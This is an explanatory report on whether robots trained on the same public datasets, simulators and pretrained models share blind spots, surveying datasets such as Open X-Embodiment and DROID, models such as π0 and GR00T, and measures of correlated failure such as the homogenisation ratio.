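# Shared robot training data and simulators as sources of correlated blind spots

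## What are robots trained on, and what is a shared blind spot?

Engineers used to program most robots by hand, one machine and one task at a time. Many robots now run a policy, a learned program that turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into movements. A policy needs a lot of training data, which is slow and expensive to gather, so developers share it. Robots from competing makers may have learned from the same public recordings, in the same simulators, or from video produced by the same generative model. If so, they may also share the same weaknesses.

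Suppose firms A and B each sell a kitchen robot. The robots have different arms and software, but both were trained on the same public set of recordings, in which the target object usually stood apart from other objects. A customer asks robot A to take a mug from a crowded shelf, and it grabs the sugar bowl beside the mug instead. Will robot B make the same mistake, and if so, did the recordings cause it?

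### How a policy learns

The most common way to train a robot is imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, usually by remote control, while the robot logs what its cameras saw and how it moved. This log is called a demonstration. Training adjusts the policy, the model that controls the robot, until its output at each logged moment is close to the movement the person made. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics*, write the result as a_t = π(o_t, l), where π is the policy, o_t is the observation at time t, l is the instruction, and a_t is the action the policy returns. This procedure trains the policy to match the person's movements without giving the reasons for them, such as why the person reached left rather than right.

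Robots can learn intricate behaviour by imitating a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations. But the TRI LBM Team (2025) point out in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* that a policy trained on a single task tends to break when the scene changes. Developers have responded by training one large model on pooled data from many tasks, and often from several embodiments (robot bodies, each with its particular arms, grippers, joints and cameras). They then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a smaller dataset for one robot or one job. Google DeepMind (2026) says its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 model needs only a few hours of data to adapt to a completely new robot body.

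Pooling training data seems to help. The TRI LBM Team at the Toyota Research Institute pretrained models on roughly 1,700 hours of demonstrations, fine-tuned them, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining set, the fine-tuned models were statistically better on 3 under normal conditions and on 10 when the team changed the conditions. Broad training data can therefore make each robot more robust, even when robots share it. Any concern about shared data has to be about the weaknesses that remain despite this benefit.

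Two kinds of pretrained policy come up repeatedly in this literature. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a model that has already learned to relate images to text, and further training makes it output robot actions. A world action model predicts future video as well as the actions. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, put the difference in two lines, where o_{<t} is what the robot has observed so far and H is the number of steps ahead:

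- VLA: (o_{<t}, l) → a_{t:t+H}
- World action model: (o_{<t}, l) → o_{t:t+H}, a_{t:t+H}

To reach into the shelf, a VLA outputs the arm's motion. A world action model outputs the motion and also predicts how the shelf will look as the hand goes in. An accurate prediction would show the sugar bowl knocked over.

The second design also makes video of people doing chores useful for training, even though such video contains no robot commands. The chipmaker NVIDIA released a world action model called GR00T 2 in November 2026. Its pretraining used about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, compared with 23,500 hours of remotely steered robots and 10,000 hours of people working with handheld grippers, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. With a mix like that, the shelf arrangements in people's videos may matter as much as those in robot labs.

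The other way to learn is trial and error, or reinforcement learning. The policy tries movements, a scoring rule rewards the ones that bring the task closer to completion, and training makes those more likely. Failed attempts on a real robot would break many mugs, so developers mostly do this in simulation. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes how Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's open-source framework for robot learning, can run thousands of simulated robots in parallel. In one workflow for humanoids, NVIDIA combines whole-body reinforcement learning in Isaac Lab with other simulated training before moving the skills to a physical machine. A policy that learns this way doesn't copy anyone's habits, but it can learn only from the objects and physics that the simulator contains.

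### The three inputs

Pooled recordings are the input closest to the real world. Open X-Embodiment combines demonstrations from many laboratories and 22 kinds of robot, and developers use it mainly for pretraining. DROID covers a single type of arm, the Franka, in varied real settings, which makes it a natural choice for fine-tuning. Such recordings capture real contact and friction. However, Wang and colleagues note that real demonstrations are so expensive to collect that they typically span a narrow range of tasks and places.

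A physics simulator replaces the room with a computer model of it. The shelf and the mug are digital assets, each with a shape, a mass and a surface, and a physics engine computes how they move, touch and slide. MuJoCo is a widely used engine, and Isaac Lab lets users choose between two others, PhysX and Newton. Simulated practice is cheap and the computer can score it automatically, but Wang and colleagues list visual artefacts, simplified contact and inaccurate physical modelling among simulation's persistent defects. Engineers call the resulting difference between performance in simulation and in the real world the sim-to-real gap. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical and visual settings during training so that the policy learns to tolerate errors in them.

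The newest of the three inputs is video from a world model, a model that predicts how a scene will look next, given a prompt or an action. NVIDIA's DreamGen pipeline uses such models to turn a small amount of human input into large amounts of synthetic robot data. NVIDIA (2026) describes a workflow for its Cosmos family of world models in which a coding agent curates, augments, generates and labels a dataset from two prompts. The selling point is footage of rare cases, such as night-time incidents, that are expensive to film. Firm A could in principle generate video of ten thousand crowded shelves, but the mugs in it might not behave like real mugs.

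### From a gap to a blind spot

In this field, the term "blind spot" can be traced fairly exactly to *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), which uses it for situations where a policy makes unexpected errors because its training environment did not match the real world. The paper's example is a driving simulator with no ambulances. A car trained there will drive on confidently when an ambulance approaches, because its internal description of the road has no feature that indicates whether an ambulance is nearby, and more training in the same simulator would not help.

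Robot A's problem is slightly different because its camera can clearly see the clutter, but training gave the policy little reason to take it into account. In both cases, a blind spot is a condition that is absent or rare in the training inputs and in which the policy fails. Both parts of this definition are necessary. If robot A had never encountered a crowded shelf in training but still took the right mug from one, the gap in its training data would not be a blind spot.

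One well-studied way a gap in training leads to failure is shortcut learning, in which the policy relies on a feature that predicted the right action during training but does not determine it. If the target always stands clear of other objects in training, the rule "close on the object that stands apart" works as well there as "close on the object the instruction names", and the two rules produce different actions only on a crowded shelf.

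In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the policy π0 on two small sets of real demonstrations. One set paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they gave the policy instruction D from viewpoint A, it carried out C instead. The training data included both viewpoint A and instruction D, but never together, so a list of the objects and tasks in a dataset will not reveal all of its gaps.

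They also worked out when to expect the problem. They measured the link between task and viewpoint by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For two sub-datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, it equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety (formally, the sum of the entropies) of tasks and viewpoints within the two sets. With one task and one viewpoint in each set, C is 0 and the viewpoint completely determines the task. Variety within each set weakens the link, and so does overlap between the sets. Pooled robot data is prone to a strong link because each laboratory tends to film its own few tasks in its own few rooms.

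### Failing together

Two robots can each have blind spots without having the same ones. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference with a hiring example. Three companies each wrongly reject two of ten excellent candidates, an error rate of 20%. If they all reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each rejects a different pair, the error rate is the same, but every candidate gets an offer.

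Suppose robots A and B are tested on the same 100 shelves and each fails on 20. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on about 4 of the same shelves by chance. If both fail on 15 of the same shelves, their failures are correlated, meaning that they fail on the same cases more often than their separate failure rates predict. For a household that owns robot A and hopes robot B can handle the shelves A fails on, this overlap matters far more than either robot's total number of failures.

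Several ordinary troubles can look like this from the outside:

- A random fault, such as a grip that slips by a millimetre, usually goes away when the robot tries the same shelf again, and it gives no reason to expect trouble from the other robot.
- A hardware fault, such as a worn gripper or a camera out of alignment, follows the machine from shelf to shelf and persists after a change of policy. It can still produce joint failure if both makers bought the same poor gripper.
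- Some shelves are hard for any robot. If the mug sits behind a locked glass door, both robots will fail, and no dataset is at fault.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that the task itself is difficult. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on picking up objects in cluttered simulated rooms, keeping only scenes where a planning program could complete the task. The task was therefore physically possible for the arm, but the planner had information about the scene that a policy working from cameras does not. TiPToP, a separate planning system that does work from images, did nearly twice as well as the best policy but still got much worse as clutter increased, so some of the difficulty probably comes from the clutter itself.

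Toups and colleagues argue that difficulty is relative to the observer, and that models may all fail on an example either because it is inherently obscure or because their training data had similar limitations. Saying that crowded shelves are just hard for today's robots therefore doesn't compete with the shared-data explanation, since shared data may be what makes them hard. A real rival would have to claim that these robots would fail on crowded shelves about as often, and on about the same shelves, whatever they had trained on.

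### How two robots come to share an input

The simplest way A and B can come to share a blind spot is by downloading the same recordings and training on them. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the "component-sharing hypothesis", that systems with common components will fail the same individuals more often. In their experiments, shared training data reliably had this effect. The experiments used datasets about people from algorithmic fairness research, so they make the hypothesis plausible for robots but don't test it on them.

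Firm B may depend on the recordings without ever opening them, because it can start from a model whose weights (the numbers set during training) already reflect them. NVIDIA and the open-source AI company Hugging Face offer GR00T 1.7, an earlier VLA, for anyone to build on. At the extreme, two firms could control their robots with the same general-purpose AI model and share nearly everything. This is now plausible, since 易 reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the robot benchmark RoboLab-120, though it took 18.56 seconds per inference.

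Systems that share weights do not necessarily fail in the same way, however. Bommasani and colleagues got mixed results when they built different systems on one pretrained model, and much depended on how they adapted it. Fine-tuning led to less uniform failure than linear probing, which leaves the pretrained model unchanged and trains only a simple layer on top. If firm B fine-tunes on its own recordings of crowded shelves, it may well fill the gap it inherited.

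Simulators can also create shared blind spots. Two firms can write their own training code and still load the same digital mug, with the same default friction, into the same physics engine. Any error in how the simulated mug slides then carries over into both firms' policies, and comparing the firms' recordings would not reveal it.

The last route is a common benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that usually runs in simulation because trials on real robots are so expensive. A benchmark can leave a gap in training data undiscovered, though unlike the other routes it doesn't put the gap there. If A and B both choose their final model by its score on tidy shelves, neither has much reason to check how it does on crowded ones. Guru and colleagues describe existing benchmarks as dominated by comparatively clean scenes.

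A developer can take several of these routes at once without meaning to. NVIDIA describes one workflow in which its own tools capture the demonstrations, supply the pretrained policy and run the simulated evaluation.

### The causal chain

The claim that shared inputs cause shared blind spots is really four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The input has a gap. Someone has to go through the recordings, assets or generated video and find that crowded shelves are missing or rare.
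2. Each policy fails there. Robots A and B must do worse on crowded shelves than on clear ones. Pretraining on varied data may carry them across the gap, in which case the chain stops here.
3. The policies fail together, on the same shelves, more often than their separate failure rates predict.
4. The shared input is the reason. Robots with different training should fail on other shelves, or filling the gap should make the joint failures go away.

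The third claim does not establish the fourth. Guru and colleagues found that their policies' results were correlated and that DROID contains little dense clutter, and they suspect that the data caused the correlation. They rightly present this as a hypothesis, because all five policies were fine-tuned on DROID and controlled the same simulated arm and gripper. The study lacks a robot C that has the same arm and a comparable policy but learned from crowded shelves.

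## Which robots share training data and simulators?

Many open research models share training data, and in at least one recent case a single public dataset and an altered copy of it supplied nearly all the robot data. But companies such as Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA train their main models mostly on data that outsiders can't download. Many robot makers now use NVIDIA's simulators and pretrained models, though some don't use them for training.

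### The public recordings

O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) built Open X-Embodiment, the larger of the two best-known collections, by pooling 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and converting them to a common format. The collection held more than a million trajectories (recordings of single attempts at a task) from 22 kinds of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones. The project involved 21 institutions.

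The laboratories chose their own tasks, cameras and methods. BridgeData V2, one of the component datasets, is 85% human-steered and 15% scripted. The Franka arm appears in the most datasets and scenes, but the xArm and Google's robot supply the most trajectories because a few of their datasets are very large.

DROID came from one coordinated campaign with one robot design. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that 50 people at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe spent 12 months recording 76,000 successful trajectories, or 350 hours, in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. They used 18 copies of the same rig, a Franka Panda arm with a Robotiq gripper and three stereo cameras on a wheeled desk. Operators steered the arm with virtual-reality hand controllers. The training data therefore covers many scenes but only one type of gripper and one camera setup, which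 suits laboratories that own the same rig.

At each new scene, the operator typed in the possible tasks, and software picked one at random for each recording so that people wouldn't favour the easy ones. The software occasionally prompted operators to nudge the desk, move a camera, change the lighting, or add or remove objects. They usually moved to a new scene after about 20 minutes. The protocol encouraged "a healthy amount of clutter", so it is a little surprising that the MolmoSpaces-CommonSense study found so little dense clutter in the recordings.

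The DROID and Open X-Embodiment datasets come from largely the same research community. All 15 institutions on the DROID paper's author list also appear on the Open X-Embodiment paper's, and Xing and colleagues treat DROID as part of Open X-Embodiment. A developer who trains on both therefore has less independent data than two unrelated datasets would provide.

Several large public datasets have appeared since. *OpenWAM* (2026), which presents an open framework for building world action models, gives the sizes of most of them because its developers pooled them to train a single video model. The table adds DROID for comparison.

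| Dataset | Trajectories | Hours | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment (49 of its datasets) | 1,300,749 | 1,911 | Many kinds of real robot |
| DROID | 76,000 | 350 | One kind of real arm |
| AgiBot World Beta | 1,003,672 | 2,976 | Real robot manipulation |
| RoboCOIN | 183,157 | 1,307 | Real two-armed robots |
| RoboMIND | 107,877 | 306 | Several kinds of robot |
| InternData-A1 | 637,498 | 7,434 | Synthetic robot manipulation |

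Comparing these datasets by trajectory count can be misleading. DROID has about 6% as many trajectories as this version of Open X-Embodiment but 18% as many hours, because its recordings average around 17 seconds and those in Open X-Embodiment average around 5.

InternData-A1, which is entirely synthetic, contains more hours of data than the rest of OpenWAM's pool combined. Developers who download it inherit any errors in the process that generated it, without running that process themselves.

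NVIDIA has started giving away data too. 易 reports that it has released 100,000 hours of first-person human video. *英伟达升级 Isaac 机器人平台，联合思灵推出人形参考平台 Agile ONE SN* (杨, 2026) describes a library of more than 2,000 simulation-ready robot and factory assets on Hugging Face. Only partners in NVIDIA's Cosmos Coalition get the full version of its human dataset, Human 1M, so those partners could have more training data in common with each other than with the rest of the field.

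### Models that depend on public data

Octo and OpenVLA, two open-source policies from 2024, clearly share much of their training data. According to Xing and colleagues, both used OXE Magic Soup++, a selection of 27 sub-datasets from Open X-Embodiment. π0 also used it, but only as a small part of its training data.

However, developers who train on Open X-Embodiment don't all use the same parts of it. Xing and colleagues note that the RT-X models, released with the collection, used only 11 heavily filtered sub-datasets, and OpenWAM's developers used 49. Other researchers have given some parts more weight and others less. If robot A's developer used 27 parts and robot B's used 11, both could truthfully say that they trained on Open X-Embodiment. But if the only examples of crowded shelves were in a part that A's developer used and B's left out, only B would have that gap in its training data.

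Researchers still rely on this collection. *VLAFlow* (2026), a comparison of ways to train VLAs, used a pretraining corpus of 5,018 hours. Of these, 1,365 came directly from Open X-Embodiment and 3,512 from OXE-AugE, an augmented version of it, so about 97% of the corpus comes from one original source. The other 141 hours came from RoboCOIN. Augmentation alters existing recordings, so it can add many hours without adding many new places or tasks.

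OpenWAM's developers used a much broader mix. Open X-Embodiment makes up about 13% of their roughly 14,600 hours of data, and InternData-A1 makes up about half. If two firms copied this mix, most of their shared data would be synthetic data and newer recordings, so they would learn little about their common gaps by auditing Open X-Embodiment alone.

### Models that depend on private data

Physical Intelligence, which develops general-purpose robot policies, has used public data in its π models without depending on it. According to *π0* (2024), open datasets, including Open X-Embodiment, BridgeData V2 and DROID, made up 9.1% of the model's pretraining mixture. The rest came from the company's own collection of 903 million timesteps, covering 68 broadly defined tasks and seven robot set-ups. The developers then fine-tuned the model for particular jobs on separate datasets, ranging from 5 hours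 for the simplest tasks to 100 hours or more for the hardest.

The 9.1% figure is the public data's share of timesteps, the moments at which a robot logs what it sees and does. The open datasets log only 2 to 10 timesteps per second. Robots that log more often produce many more timesteps in an hour, so the public share could be larger if measured in hours. The public data may also matter more than its share suggests, since it covers a wide range of objects and places, while the company designed its own collection to teach complex, dexterous tasks such as clearing tables. Even so, the developers supplied roughly nine-tenths of the mixture themselves.

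Xing and colleagues make a stronger claim about the next model in the series, π0.5. They write that it and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics "largely eschew OXE [Open X-Embodiment] altogether". For π0.5, this is true only of the second stage of training. *π0.5* (2025) lists Open X-Embodiment among the pretraining data, along with the company's own laboratory recordings, web data, about 400 hours of mobile robots doing chores in around 100 homes, and recordings of fixed arms in other homes. The developers trained on this mixture for 280,000 steps, then dropped the laboratory data, including Open X-Embodiment, and trained for another 80,000 steps with home recordings as the only robot data.

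Open X-Embodiment was in the mixture for more than three-quarters of the training steps but absent at the end. The developers also trained comparison models on mobile-robot data alone. These did significantly worse, even when their data came from the test homes, so the other pretraining sources left a lasting benefit. But the comparison removed all of those sources at once, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from Open X-Embodiment or whether any gaps from the earlier phase also persisted.

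The claim about Gemini Robotics is harder to assess. Xing and colleagues say its developers used a controlled dataset that held environments and robot bodies fixed while varying other things. This is plausible, and if true, it would be evidence against heavy sharing. But Xing and colleagues overstated the case for π0.5 and may have done so here too.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) lists "open-source robot datasets" among the model's training data but doesn't give their names or proportions. The rest of the data includes the company's own demonstrations, first-person human video, web data and many runs by earlier policies, some of them failures. The developers label each run for quality and mistakes so that the new model can learn from bad runs without copying them. A flaw that nobody labelled could still pass from an earlier policy to the new model. Two customers' robots built on different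 π models might therefore share a weakness that came from an older policy and appears in no public dataset.

NVIDIA's GR00T models matter mainly as starting points for other firms' robots. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes the first model's training data as a pyramid, with web and human video at the base, synthetic data in the middle and real-robot data at the top. For GR00T N1.5, NVIDIA's researchers used a world-model pipeline, GR00T-Dreams, to generate synthetic training data. They developed the model in 36 hours, according to NVIDIA's *Enhance robot learning with synthetic trajectory data generated by world foundation models*.

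GR00T 2 relies more heavily on the lower levels of the pyramid. About 92% of the pretraining hours listed in the previous section are human video, and only about 5% come from remotely steered robots. If all 1,911 hours of Open X-Embodiment had gone into GR00T 2, they would have made up at most 8% of the remotely steered hours and less than half a percent of the total. Public robot recordings therefore can't be a large share of its pretraining hours.

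Human video is now the training data that robots are more likely to share. NVIDIA has released 100,000 hours of it, equal to about a quarter of the human video used to train GR00T 2, and any competitor can train on those hours. More human video also seems to improve performance. 易 reports that when NVIDIA increased the amount in a controlled comparison, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

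The table separates what went into pretraining from what came later.

| Model | Robot recordings in pretraining | Later training | Simulated or generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo, OpenVLA | Open X-Embodiment | Depends on who adopts the model | None in Open X-Embodiment |
| π0 | 9.1% open datasets, the rest private | Separate dataset for each job | None listed |
| π0.5 | Private recordings and Open X-Embodiment | Home recordings, without Open X-Embodiment | None listed |
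| π0.7 | Private recordings, runs by earlier policies, unnamed open datasets | None for particular tasks | Generated images of the next subgoal |
| GR00T N1, N1.5 | Real-robot data as the smallest layer | Synthetic data from GR00T-Dreams (N1.5) | Middle layer of the pyramid (N1) |
| GR00T 2 | 23,500 hours of remotely steered robots | One to five demonstrations per new task in NVIDIA's tests | Policy built on the Cosmos world model |

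When companies record most of their own training data, that is strong evidence against blaming a public dataset for blind spots their robots share. If Open X-Embodiment contains no crowded shelves, two such companies' robots will both inherit that gap only if both companies' private recordings lack crowded shelves too. This could easily happen, since the companies may choose similar places to record. But then those similar choices would be the cause, and fixing the public dataset might not help much.

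Robots trained on separate data can still start from the same pretrained model. Physical Intelligence built π0 on PaliGemma and π0.7 on Gemma 3, both vision-language models that Google released publicly. OpenWAM's developers started from Wan2.2, an existing video model. If one of these models represents some kind of object poorly, robots built on it could share that weakness even if their makers have never exchanged recordings.

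### Who uses NVIDIA's simulators and world models

*NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) reports that ABB Robotics, KUKA, NEURA Robotics, Universal Robots and several other European companies are building on NVIDIA's robotics platform. Rojas concludes that the industry appears to be converging on fewer software foundations. That may be true, but companies use different parts of the platform, which includes onboard computers, an operating layer, simulators, world models and a ready-made policy.

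According to 杨, ABB and KUKA use Omniverse, NVIDIA's software for building detailed virtual environments, to simulate factories and test installations before building them. An error in such a simulation might lead an engineer to put a robot in the wrong place, but it wouldn't give a learned policy a blind spot, because no policy is learning from the simulation. This evidence therefore doesn't justify counting ABB and KUKA as firms that train in a common simulator.

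Other companies do use the parts that shape a policy. Rojas reports that Sereact trains its goods-handling system, Cortex, with GR00T and NVIDIA's Cosmos Transfer world model, and runs it on arms from Universal Robots. Bear Robotics is further training GR00T for warehouse work and returns. However, a partner list can contain more names than there are separate systems. 杨 names Universal Robots and Sereact together as users of GR00T for goods handling, and both names may well refer to the same system.

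Docca says that Foxconn is applying GR00T 2, the newest model, to automation in server manufacturing, Nexuni is testing it for laundry, and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial work. Tests and evaluations are some way from deployment, but if these projects get that far, a laundry robot and a server-factory robot will have been built from the same starting weights.

Docca also describes MicroAGI, a company working on robots that swap Ethernet cables. It starts from GR00T 2 and trains it further by reinforcement learning in Isaac Lab 3.0, with Newton as the physics engine. A competitor that made the same choices would have the same pretrained policy, underlying world model and simulated physics. But MicroAGI also uses AI agents to build and calibrate its simulated environments. If each firm calibrates carefully against its own cables and robot arms, some of the simulator's errors should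 shrink or at least differ between firms.

Two firms that both train robots in Isaac Lab may have used different physics engines, since it works with either PhysX or Newton. They could still share errors in the shape or mass of objects if both loaded the objects from NVIDIA's asset library.

Robot developers can use a Cosmos model directly, as Sereact does, or get Cosmos as part of the GR00T 2 policy, even if they never generate video. The current family, Cosmos 3, came out on May 31, 2026, and NVIDIA offers it under an open licence in three sizes, from 4 billion to 64 billion parameters. Developers can also train it further before they generate anything, and one of NVIDIA's reference workflows uses OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra to help with this. Two firms that say they use Cosmos may therefore be using noticeably different models.

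Some prominent developers use alternatives to NVIDIA's models. Rojas lists Figure AI's Helix system and various proprietary industrial systems as competitors to NVIDIA's approach. Physical Intelligence built the world model in π0.7 on BAGEL, an image-generation model with no connection to Cosmos. The world model generates an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the policy uses that image as a target. Ai and colleagues trained the policy partly on these generated images, so it could pick up errors from BAGEL, but there is no particular reason to expect the same errors in a robot built on Cosmos.

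### Robots in laboratories and robots at work

Most models with detailed training records are research models or general-purpose starting points. Sharing is likely to increase in laboratories. Agile Robots plans to release the Agile ONE SN, a humanoid for researchers, in early 2027 with GR00T already installed, and 杨 reports interest from Stanford and ETH Zurich. Laboratories that buy it will have the same body, hands and initial policy, which will make it easier to repeat one another's experiments but harder to work out which shared component caused a failure.

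Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit already does paid work and has a documented link to a common simulator. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) states that Agility uses Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab to train Digit's whole-body control, and that it has deployed the robot with GXO Logistics and the manufacturer Schaeffler. Whole-body control governs how the robot balances and coordinates its limbs, so an error in the simulated physics could affect how Digit handles a slippery floor or a heavy box. Another humanoid trained in the same simulator might have the same trouble.

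The link doesn't extend to what Digit has learned about objects and places. A company can train a robot's balance in Isaac Lab and teach it to recognise boxes from its own warehouse recordings or somebody else's. A warehouse manager who runs Digit alongside another Isaac-trained humanoid has some reason to expect both to slip on the same wet floor, but not yet to expect both to pick up the wrong box.

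## How can shared failure be measured?

To find out whether two robots fail together, testers have to run both on the same cases and record each result, because separate failure rates don't show how much the failures overlap.

### Joint failure

Call the two failure rates p1 and p2, and call the share of cases on which both robots fail the joint failure rate. If the failures are independent, the joint rate is p1 × p2, or 1% when each robot fails 10% of the time. The correlation ρ measures the departure from independence. It is 0 when A's result gives no information about B's, and 1 when the two always succeed and fail together. The joint failure rate is

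p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. When both failure rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a ρ of 0.3 adds 2.7 percentage points to the 1% expected by chance, making the joint failure rate 3.7%. If the failures overlapped completely, the joint rate would be 10%.

The joint rate can't exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, because the robots can't both fail on more cases than the better one fails on. It also can't be lower than p1 + p2 − 1. This lower limit is negative for robots that each fail on 10% of cases, so it has no effect, but two robots that each fail on 60% of a hard benchmark must both fail on at least 20% of it, however different their training was.

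In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) apply the same formula to pairs of language models that judge the same claims. If one model is wrong on 10% of claims and the other on 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of claims when their errors are independent, and on at most 5% when they are not. Even at that maximum, ρ is only about 0.69, because the worse model also makes mistakes that the better one avoids. The paper therefore also reports ρ as a fraction of the highest value the two error rates allow.

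One study suggests that lowering the correlation between models can reduce shared failure less than expected. It tested 15 models from five families using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, that share rose slightly.

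Two robots that each fail on 20% of cases, with no correlation between their failures, fail together on 4% of cases. Two that each fail on 10%, with a correlation of 0.3, fail together on 3.7%. A household choosing a backup robot should therefore consider its failure rate as well as where its training data came from.

### The homogenisation ratio

Bommasani and colleagues use the homogenisation ratio, which extends easily to more than two systems. It is the observed rate at which all the systems fail on the same case, divided by the rate expected if they failed independently. A value of 1 means that joint failures are as common as chance predicts, and 0 means that the systems never all fail on the same case. In the earlier example, robots A and B each failed on 20 of 100 shelves and shared 15 of those failures, against 4 expected by chance, so the ratio is 15/4 = 3.75.

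The table gives the ratio for several pairs of robots with equal failure rates. The last column shows how useful B would be as a backup.

| Each robot fails on | ρ | Both fail on | Homogenisation ratio | Share of A's failures that B handles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1% | 1 | 90% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 3.7% | 3.7 | 63% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 10 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 2.2 | 56% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 15% | 3.75 | 25% |

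The ratio is meant to measure overlap separately from accuracy, but its maximum depends on accuracy. For two robots, the maximum is 1 divided by the larger failure rate, so it is 2 if each robot fails half the time and 100 if each fails 1% of the time. Comparing ratios therefore makes most sense between pairs with similar failure rates.

The ratio also becomes unstable with more robots. Five independent robots that each fail on 20% of shelves would all fail together on about 0.03% of shelves. If that happens once in a test of 100 shelves, the ratio jumps to 31. Bommasani and colleagues found that trends in their data could be unstable for much the same reason, since there are few cases where every model fails.

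They also calculate the ratio for groups, using each group's average failure rate instead of individual results. A robot tester could do this by type of kitchen when two robots haven't been tested in the same kitchens. But averaging can hide overlap. In their experiments on US census data, the ratio for racial groups was close to 1, while the ratio for individuals was consistently higher. Similarly, two robots could do equally well on crowded shelves overall but repeatedly fail on the same few shelves.

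### Testing the component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani and colleagues trained models on credit records and census data to test whether shared training data leads to shared failures, as the component-sharing hypothesis predicts. Each model in a set had a different task. For example, one predicted whether a person was employed, and another predicted whether the same person had health insurance. The models in a set all learned from the same random sample of people in the "fixed" condition, and from separate random samples of the same size in the "disjoint" condition.

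The fixed condition generally produced more homogeneous failures across three datasets and four types of model. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. In some runs, however, the failures of models with separate samples overlapped as much or more.

The two conditions also converged as the samples grew, since large random samples from one source are similar. The experiment has limited relevance to robots because it tests the effect of sharing a sample, and two robot makers could use different samples from the same source. Two random halves of DROID, for example, would contain different recordings, but neither would contain anything the operators never filmed.

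The results for shared pretrained models fit the hypothesis less well. In the vision tests, models had to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some started from CLIP, a model pretrained on a large collection of images and text from the web, and others used the same architecture but started from random weights. The models trained from scratch should have overlapped least, since they had no pretrained weights in common, but they overlapped the most.

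Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch all picked up the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others. If this is right, two robots that start from the same broadly trained policy could share fewer failures than two that learn only from the same small set of recordings. That would fit the Toyota Research Institute's finding that pretraining improved robustness, though its experiments didn't measure shared failures.

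In the language tests, all the models started from the same pretrained model, RoBERTa, and differed in how much of it was changed in training. Failures were most homogeneous with linear probing, which changes none of the pretrained weights, as the hypothesis predicts. But they were about as homogeneous with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every weight, as with a lighter method that changes only 0.08% of them. The number of weights two robots share is therefore a poor predictor of how often they will fail together.

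### What retraining can fix

If several firms have only one dataset between them, can they still train robots that fail on different shelves? *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a mathematical version of this question for models that give yes-or-no answers. In the paper, a learning procedure is monoculture-robust if it can turn one dataset into several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case.

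A number called the seed controls the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Whether retraining with new seeds makes the firms' failures less alike depends on where those failures come from. If a dataset contains a few crowded shelves, some seeds may produce a policy that handles them and others a policy that doesn't, so retraining has a good chance of giving the firms different failures. If the dataset contains no crowded shelves, most seeds will produce policies that fail in the same way, and retraining will help very little.

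For failures that come from the seed, Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee. It requires a stable training procedure: with the same seed, two independently drawn datasets must lead to the same answer on a given case with probability at least 1 − r. Let q be the chance that a single training run gets that case wrong. If q is below one half, then for at least a 1 − √r share of possible datasets, the chance that k separately seeded models all fail is at most

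(2q + √r)^k

If q = 5% and r = 1%, then for at least 90% of datasets, three models would all fail at most 0.8% of the time. When changing the dataset rarely changes the answer, most failures must come from the seed, and each new model gets a new seed, so the models rarely fail together.

For failures that come from the dataset, they prove a limit instead. Suppose exactly one type of kitchen requires an unusual action and the shared data doesn't include that type, so every recording supports the usual action. An accurate model can take the unusual action in only a few of the kitchen types it wasn't trained on, because the usual action is right in all the others. A handful of such models will therefore probably all fail in the one type that requires the unusual action.

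The only general remedy is to collect enough data to make the omission unlikely. To keep the chance of joint failure below a target γ, the dataset may have to grow by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). This is a worst-case result. For some learning problems no method can do better, but others may be easier. A robot might manage an unfamiliar kitchen because it resembles familiar ones, but in the proof's example a model can't work out the answer from similar cases.

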